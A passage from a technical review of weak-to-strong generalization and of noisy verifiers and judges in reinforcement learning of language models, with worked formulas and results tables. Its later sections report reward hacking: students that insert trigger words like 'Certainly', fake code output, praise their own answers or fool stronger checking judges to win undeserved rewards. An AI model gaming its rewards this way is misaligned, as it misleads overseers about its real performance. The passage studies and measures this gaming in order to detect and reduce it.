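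Increasing the number of labels from 10,000 to a million would hardly help, because almost all of the remaining error comes from the shared features. The developer could also train the student directly on the 1,000 recorded outcomes, which gives an error of about d_s/n = 0.020. Compared with this, training on the supervisor's labels halves the error when the overlap is 10 and gives no improvement when it is 20.

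The formula covers only errors that would change if the supervisor were trained on a different sample. If the people who recorded the outcomes favour long answers, the supervisor learns the same bias from every sample, and the student learns it in full if length is one of its features. Dong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the recorded outcomes have only random errors and that both models can represent the truth almost perfectly. They say that cases where systematic error dominates need further study.

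Their simulations agree with the formula. With 200 features for the supervisor, 100 for the student and an overlap of 10, the student could beat both its supervisor and a student trained directly on the recorded outcomes, given a moderate n and enough labels. With an overlap of 90, it still beat the supervisor but not the directly trained student. When the random noise was about as small as the error from the models' inability to represent the truth, the student could fail to beat even its supervisor.

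The evidence from real data is weaker than it looks. In one experiment, five image models from the ResNet family learned to estimate people's ages from photographs and then labelled photographs for a student built on CLIP, another image model. The student tended to close more of the gap when the estimated overlap was a smaller share of the supervisor's dimensions. But the models have different numbers of raw features, so Dong and colleagues matched them with a random transformation before measuring the overlap, which removes any real alignment between the two models. Multiplying the two models' dimensions and dividing by the smaller number of raw features reproduces all five overlap estimates to within 0.2%.

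| Supervisor | Dimensions | Estimated overlap with the student | Overlap calculated from the sizes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 194 | 167.6 | 167.9 |
| ResNet34 | 150 | 130.0 | 129.8 |
| ResNet50 | 522 | 301.1 | 301.1 |
| ResNet101 | 615 | 354.5 | 354.7 |
| ResNet152 | 589 | 339.9 | 339.7 |

The experiment therefore shows that some supervisors were more useful than others, but it doesn't show that shared features were the reason. Another test on the same photographs is more convincing. When Dong and colleagues added random noise to the recorded ages, the student recovered a larger share of the gap, as we would expect if the student mainly removes errors caused by noise in the supervisor's training data.

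### Mistakes among similar cases

Lang and colleagues (2024) argue that a student that copies a supervisor's mistake must contradict the supervisor's correct labels on similar cases, which they call neighbours. A film review and its paraphrases are neighbours, for example. The argument applies even if the supervisor's mistakes involve no randomness. Suppose ten neighbouring reviews are all positive, the supervisor labels eight of them correctly, and the student gives all ten the same answer. Answering "positive" contradicts two labels and answering "negative" contradicts eight, so training favours "positive". But if the supervisor mislabels six of the ten, training favours "negative", and the student gets all ten wrong.

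Their theorem turns this into a limit on the student's error. Let α be the share of a class that the supervisor mislabels and d the share of cases in which the student disagrees with the labels. Without further assumptions, the student's true error rate can be as high as d + α. If the student always gives neighbours the same answer, the limit falls to

d + α(1 − 1.5c)

where c measures how well the correctly labelled cases connect to the mislabelled ones. To find c, take any sufficiently large group of correctly labelled cases that the student gets right. Divide the share of mislabelled cases with a neighbour in this group by the group's share of all correctly labelled cases. The lowest such ratio is c. If α and d are both 0.2 and c is 0.9, the student's error rate is at most 0.13, which is better than the supervisor's. If c is 0.5, the limit is 0.25, and the theorem no longer promises an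 improvement.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, with their "incredible" and "horrible" rule as the supervisor. The student was a linear classifier on sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of a text from a pretrained model). Language models generated the neighbours by paraphrasing. The student's error rates below are the worst of five training runs.

| True class | Estimated c | Error rate of the rule | Limit from the theory | Error rate of the student |
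|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The theory correctly predicted which class would improve. However, this result comes from a single task. Lang and colleagues could also search for the worst-connected group only by trial and error, so the true values of c may be lower.

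### What the student's misfit reveals

A student that drops errors fits its labels imperfectly, and the size of the misfit is informative. Charikar et al. (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use it to predict how much a student will improve on its supervisor. The linear case shows why this can work. Least squares leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with all of the student's features. If those features can represent the truth, it follows that

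supervisor's squared error = student's misfit to the labels + student's squared error

In the example with an overlap of 10, this is 0.10 = 0.09 + 0.01. The misfit equals the improvement, and a developer can measure it without trusted labels.

The misfit does not measure how much error remains. With a misfit of 0.09, the remaining error could be 0.01 or 1, depending on how wrong the supervisor was. If the supervisor's only error is a length bias, a student that uses length will have no misfit. Also, if the student's features cannot represent the truth, part of the misfit is truth that the student has failed to learn.

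### Penalties on the student

Developers often restrict a student deliberately, for example with ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of their squares, to the loss. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) study a supervisor and a student that are both trained this way. They prove that the student can outperform the supervisor if the supervisor's λ was too small, though with few labels this requires further conditions, and that it can never do so if the supervisor's λ was optimal or too large.

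In one version of their setting there are 500 features, the supervisor trains on 2,000 cases, and the noise variance is 1. The squares of the true coefficients add up to 1. Without a penalty, the supervisor's squared error is about 1/3. A student with the same features and unlimited labels multiplies each of the supervisor's coefficients by s = 1/(1 + λ), so its squared error is

(1 − s)² + s²/3

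The first part is the error from shrinking the true effects, and the second is the supervisor's remaining noise. At λ = 1/3, the total error is 0.25. Any penalty between 0 and 1 gives the student a lower error than the supervisor. But if the supervisor had used its best penalty of 0.25, its error would have been 0.24, and further shrinking could only increase that error.

A supervisor with too large a penalty makes mean-reverting errors, because its labels understate the differences between cases. A student with its own penalty understates them further. Before adding a penalty to every student as a precaution, a developer should therefore check whether the supervisor's labels already understate these differences.

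Moniri and Hassani also describe two advantages that a pretrained student can have over a well-tuned supervisor. The student may have learned in pretraining which directions matter for the task, so that its penalty mostly removes noise. It may also have learned something difficult that the supervisor never did, such as logical reasoning, and need the labels only to learn something easier, such as the vocabulary of a new language. They prove that a simple network can learn the easy part in one training step while keeping the difficult part, but warn that too much training on the supervisor's labels can erase the difficult part.

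### Training time

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows a linear student through training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the student's coefficients a little at each step, and changes them fastest in the directions in which the student's features vary most. Suppose each step closes 1% of the remaining gap between the student's coefficient and the supervisor's in one direction, and 0.001% in another. After 1,000 steps, the student has learned practically all of the supervisor's coefficient in the first direction and about 1% of it in the second, and has copied the same shares of the supervisor's errors.

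If the truth lies mostly in the fast directions, this filters out some of the supervisor's errors. Wu and colleagues prove that the student then has a lower average error than its supervisor once it has enough labels, provided that both models can represent the truth. In their simulation, the error was lowest at an intermediate point in training. It rose later because the student eventually learns the slow directions too. After 500,000 steps at the same rate, the student in the example has learned more than 99% of the second coefficient.

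The filter separates directions by how fast the student learns them, regardless of whether they carry truth or error. Length varies a lot between answers, and a language model probably represents it strongly. If so, a student would learn a bias towards length early, along with the truth, and stopping early would not remove it. This fits the finding of Burns and colleagues that students copied errors much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest prompts.

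Wu and colleagues also calculate that a student has an additional error, even with unlimited data, when its supervisor cannot represent part of the truth that the student could have learned from correct labels. The student that learned slopes of (1, 0) from a supervisor who saw only X1 is an example. Limited training does not help here, because the labels omit part of the truth rather than add errors to it.

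### Stronger students and more labels

All of these protections can fail as students improve and labels accumulate. If the student's features include all 100 of the supervisor's, the overlap is 100 and the formula gives the student an error of 0.1, the same as the supervisor's. A student that can tell a review from its paraphrase can give them different answers, so it can copy the supervisor's mistake on one and still answer the other correctly. More labels also allow more training steps, so the student eventually learns even the slow directions. With a strong enough student and enough labels, the student imitates its supervisor, as in the original result.

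This can be consistent with the finding that larger students copied fewer errors, because reproducing the supervisor's particular mistakes may require far more ability than outperforming it at the task. Copying could therefore decline as students grow and increase again much later. The experiments with language models do not show at what student size the increase would begin.

One proposed remedy is to limit the total influence of the labels. Suppose a student weighs two hypotheses, that it should report the truth and that it should report whatever the supervisor would say. Each mistaken label is evidence for the second hypothesis. If each one doubles the odds of that hypothesis, ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024. Treating each label as weaker evidence only slows this growth. If each mistaken label raises the odds by 10%, a hundred of them multiply the odds by almost 14,000.

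The influence of each additional label must therefore shrink fast enough for the total to stay finite. If the first mistaken label doubles the odds in favour of the error, and each later one raises the log odds by half as much as the one before, all the labels together can multiply the odds by at most 4. A student that began with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the truth would still favour it by at least 25 to 1.

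This is a target for a training method, not yet a method. It requires a way to measure how much a label influences a neural network, and the learning rate (the size of the training steps) is only a rough substitute for that measure. It also doesn't specify how large the total should be. Too low a limit would keep the student from learning what the supervisor knows, and under any limit, the patterns the student learns first may be wrong. The limit also gives no new reason to expect good answers on cases unlike those in training or beyond human ability.

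### What a developer can count on

A developer can reasonably expect a student to drop some of the errors that arise by chance from the supervisor's training sample, and can test this without trusted labels. The developer trains two supervisors, A and B, in the same way on two random samples of equal size, trains the student on A's labels only, and then compares the student's answers with A's on new yes-or-no cases where A and B disagree. If the student has learned nothing peculiar to A, it should match A in about half of these cases, because the two supervisors differ only by chance. With 400 cases the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a student that matches A in 60% of them is clearly reproducing some of A's peculiarities.

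The test cannot detect a bias that A and B share, because they do not disagree about it. Limited data and training also do not reliably prevent the student from learning such a bias, especially if it depends on an easily detected cue such as length or tone. The developer still has to withhold the cue, as in co-training, or measure the bias with trusted labels and correct it.

A good result also holds only for the student that produced it. A larger model, a longer training run or ten times as many labels can each allow a student to learn an error that was previously noise, even if the supervisor and the inputs stay the same. The developer should repeat the checks after any of these changes, including the error regression, which should now use the student's predictions in place of the supervisor's labels.

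## When the errors are in rewards and the student chooses its own outputs

So far, the student has learned from a fixed set of labelled cases. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, the supervisor scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The regressors are now the features of these answers, and training shifts their distribution towards features the supervisor scores highly, including any it scores highly by mistake.

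Developers train many reasoning models with rewards for the models' own outputs. The supervisor is often a verifier, a program or model that checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) distinguish two mistakes. A false positive accepts a wrong answer, as when a short list of tests misses a bug. A false negative rejects a right answer, as when a checker that compares text rejects "0.5" because the listed answer is "1/2". On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. A language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

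### Random errors rescale the reward

Let r* be the correct reward, a0 the false-positive rate and a1 the false-negative rate. If these rates depend only on whether the answer is right, the misclassification formula for labels also applies to rewards:

E(reward | r*) = a0 + (1 − a0 − a1) · r*

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. The student writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm subtracts their average reward from each reward. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The subtraction removes a0, which is the same for every answer, and leaves the correct advantage multiplied on average by

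J = 1 − a0 − a1

Suppose half of the answers are right, a0 is 0.2 and a1 is 0.1. Right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so the group average is 0.55. The average advantages are then +0.35 and −0.35, instead of the +0.5 and −0.5 they would be without errors. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the training steps but not their direction. The errors therefore don't change the direction of learning as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1.

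The subtraction also removes any other error that adds the same amount to every answer to a question. If a judge gives an extra point to all answers about medicine, a student trained on its scores as labels would learn this bias, but GRPO cancels it. GRPO is affected only by errors that differ between answers to the same question.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate how the share p of wrong answers changes during training. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong way to answer, p changes at the rate

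−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero however small J is, provided the student sometimes gives the right answer to begin with. Random errors then affect how fast the student learns, but not where it ends up. This changes if the developer adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, as many do. Training then stops where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J leaves more wrong answers at that point.

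Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the pass/fail results of the unit tests. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
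| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning in every row. The claim about where training ends is harder to judge, because training stopped after two passes through the problems and the noisier runs might have caught up later.

At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, and the formula suggests why. For a problem that the student gets wrong 87% of the time, σ is about 0.44 with only false positives and 0.19 with only false negatives, so at the same J the student learns more than twice as fast with only false negatives. When most answers are wrong, false positives add many undeserved rewards, and the few deserved ones stand out less.

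### Redrawn errors and permanent ones

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. Each time a problem came up, there was a chosen probability that they reversed every test result for all its answers. A reversal flips the sign of every advantage, so if it happens 20% of the time, the expected advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one.

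| Probability of reversal | Score late in training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

The score is roughly the share of tests passed on 90 new problems. The small losses are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Errors seemed to lower the score more when they differed between answers to the same problem. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual answers with 10% probability, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups and 0.900 for clean rewards.

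Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, put the errors in the answer key instead. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems paired with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Other researchers had found that training on these data was almost as good as training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked the supposedly wrong answers and removed 16.4% of the data, mostly because the answers were right. A model trained on the remaining data was 8 to 10 points less accurate than one trained on correct answers.

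The difference between the two kinds of noise becomes clear if we calculate J for a single question. Under 20% reversals, every question has an expected J of 0.6, and a wrong verdict in one round is usually right in the next. If the answer key is wrong, however, the verifier rejects every right answer to that question, every time. So a1 is 1 and

J = 1 − a0 − 1 = −a0

which is never positive. Here a0 is the share of the student's wrong answers that match the key. It is high in this experiment, because the key contains a mistake that the model tends to make. In training, the model earned 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from correct ones.

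An average error rate doesn't show this. If 10% of the questions have wrong keys, J can be well above zero on average while training still pushes the student towards its own mistakes on those questions. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two papers in the same way, by noting that one has random flips while the other has labels that follow the model's own errors.

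The papers also emphasize different noise rates and use different baselines. "Good enough" refers to noise rates of up to about 30%, and "destructive" mainly to rates of 50% and 100%. Both papers compare the noisy runs with clean training, but Zhu and Kang add a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. The model trained on wrong keys did no better than this format-only model. It did beat the untrained model on a single attempt, but better formatting could explain that gain. Plesner and colleagues' results have a similar complication, because they penalized answers without a code block at every noise level. Even with 50% reversals, their students reached a peak of about 0.60, up from 0.49 before training.

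Human mistakes resemble the permanent kind. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions from a dataset for writing database queries and found errors in 372 of the human annotations. Training on the corrected version rather than the original raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models. A method that corrects for random errors did not reliably help, and in the mathematics experiments it failed even with the true error rates.

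### How a rewarded feature spreads

Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, given the correct reward, it is independent of the question and the answer, and systematic if it depends on a property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Random errors are non-differential and systematic errors are differential. Reinforcement learning adds a problem because the student can change how often a systematic error occurs.

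Suppose a student is right 20% of the time, and 30% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong answers open in a confident tone. Two verifiers each accept every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. The random verifier accepts a new random set of wrong answers in each round, while the tone-biased verifier accepts the wrong answers that open confidently. Each round of training doubles the weight of accepted answers relative to rejected ones.

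| Round | Right answers, random verifier | Right answers, tone-biased verifier | Confident openings, tone-biased verifier | False-positive rate, tone-biased verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 28% | 28% | 42% | 46% |
| 2 | 37% | 34% | 52% | 63% |
| 5 | 68% | 44% | 66% | 93% |
| 10 | 95% | 45% | 68% | almost 100% |

The two verifiers start with the same error rates, and their students make the same progress in the first round. After that, the random verifier's false-positive rate stays at 30%, and its student keeps improving. The tone-biased verifier gives the same reward to a confident wrong answer as to a right one, so both become more common until they make up almost all of the student's answers. This verifier's J falls from 0.7 to almost 0, and the share of all answers that get the wrong verdict rises from 24% to 54%. This happens because the student's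 answers change while the verifier's rule stays the same. A developer who watched only the average reward would see it climb from 44% to almost 100%.

The result is worse if the feature interferes with getting the answer right. Suppose the student can also use a second method, whose answers always contain the feature but are never right. The student can't tell in advance which of its usual answers will be right, so its usual method gets an average reward of 0.2, while the second method gets 1. Training moves the student to the second method on every question, and its accuracy falls towards zero.

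### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced all of these outcomes by adding errors to a perfect verifier. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, using a variant of GRPO for 500 steps. The table shows how often each model solved a new problem on a single attempt. Before training, the rate was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

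| Error added to the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
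| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives behaved much like random noise, because the student can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. Even rejecting every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen began to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector err. But random noise was sometimes harmful. OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its right answers at random.

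The effect of systematic false positives depended on what triggered them. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then got the same reward, so the student had little left to learn from. When the trigger was the word "Certainly", the models put it at the start and mostly reasoned correctly, but their accuracy stalled. When the trigger was "python", they wrote something that looked like code and made up its output.

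To explain the difference between triggers, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average correct advantage of the answers that contain a trigger, which is positive if these answers are right more often than others. They trained a separate OLMo model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Average correct advantage | Correct reward at the end |
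|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that tended to appear in right answers became more common as those answers did, and learning levelled off early. A common phrase that tended to appear in wrong answers came to dominate the student's outputs and destroyed its accuracy. A rarer phrase of this kind disappeared, because right answers were also rewarded and seldom contained it.

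The initial error rate predicted these results poorly. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of near misses to one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the students ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The results also depended on how reliably a trigger worked. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, the students no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% they did not exploit it at all. Gupta and Joshi note that there is a theory of random errors but not yet one of errors that a student can exploit, so nobody can calculate such thresholds in advance.

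### Why withholding inputs protects less

A student that learns from labels can copy a supervisor's reaction to a cue only if its inputs reveal the cue, so withholding the cue can prevent this. A student in reinforcement learning writes the answer, so it produces many of the cues itself. If its tone happens to vary and confident answers earn higher rewards, training makes it more confident, even if it doesn't know what the supervisor looked at. The developer also can't hold length or tone at its average after training, because training has changed the student's output itself.

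Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how long such a discovery takes. They model a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise, the same split as for labels. They train Qwen3-4B with a judge that adds half a point for one feature, such as certain words, a particular layout or praise of the answer's own quality. Nobody told the student about the bonus. In six of eight settings, it began to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 steps. In the other two it never did, probably because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

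The student discovered a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On a task about following instructions, it began to exploit the bonus for certain words, which were slightly more common in successful answers, at step 116. It began to exploit the bonus for self-praise, which was much less common in successful answers, only at step 478. Training on good answers spreads any feature that goes with them, which gives the student more chances to discover the bonus. This pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from six cases. Exploiting a bonus could do a lot of damage. On a health benchmark, the student that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the unbiased judge.

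Real judges have such weaknesses even when no one adds them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model judge tended to accept answers that opened as if reasoning would follow, and 94% of the student's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

Whether an error matters depends on what the student can produce. Egashira and colleagues also tried the "python" trigger on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier because it never wrote the word during training. A more capable student, or one with more varied outputs, might have written it.

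It may work better to withhold the cue from the supervisor. If a judge favours confident openings, the developer can remove the opening or have another model rephrase the answer before the judge sees it. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, researchers trained a student on scores from a model that grades reasoning steps, and 43% of the gain in reward vanished when they rephrased the student's responses. Rephrasing can also introduce or repair mistakes, so the developer would have to check it against trusted labels.

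### Persistent errors that did not spread

A verifier can make the same mistakes throughout training without the student learning from the mistaken feedback. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compares two sets of tests for the same 250 Python problems. The original set has about three tests per problem and accepts some wrong programs every time they appear. The other has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps using each set to compute rewards, with five runs per set.

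The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new problems, the two groups of students differed by only 0.20 points, and the data rule out a loss of more than about 0.75 points. The share of undeserved rewards did not grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of training.

The likely reason is that the mistakes had no common trigger. The wrong programs were real attempts with a different bug for each problem, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong programs. A bug that slips past the tests for one problem doesn't help on other problems, whereas the word "python" earns a reward on every question, so a student that learns it on one question can use it on all the others. Zhang's models were small and the training short, so a stronger student might still find a general way to write programs that pass weak tests. The rest of the literature also covers a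 narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a student, 44 use a Qwen model, and few of the students have more than 32 billion parameters.

### Measuring the error as the student changes

Training changes the distribution of the student's answers, so an error regression on the untrained student's answers becomes outdated, and the developer has to keep sampling the student's current answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a lightweight version, in which the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family both score the same answers every 20 steps. The gap between their scores stays constant if one judge is simply more generous, but grows if the student is learning to exploit the training judge.

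Plesner and colleagues observed this pattern when they replaced the unit tests with language model judges. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the judge's scores kept rising while the student's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the student reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached in clean training. They did only one training run with each judge, and the judges differed in more than their accuracy.

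A developer who has a correct verifier for some of the training steps can train on its rewards directly. Egashira and colleagues found that using one in every tenth step was enough to make learning slower to take off where it would otherwise have plateaued. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they needed it in every second step. The students usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with right answers. The faulty verifier then accepted all their outputs, so only the correct one still provided a useful training signal.

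A stronger judge can still be wrong, though. In another study from the survey, students trained with judges that reason before scoring learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to check them. The difference between any two supervisors' scores leaves out the errors they share, so the developer still needs trusted labels for some of the student's current answers.
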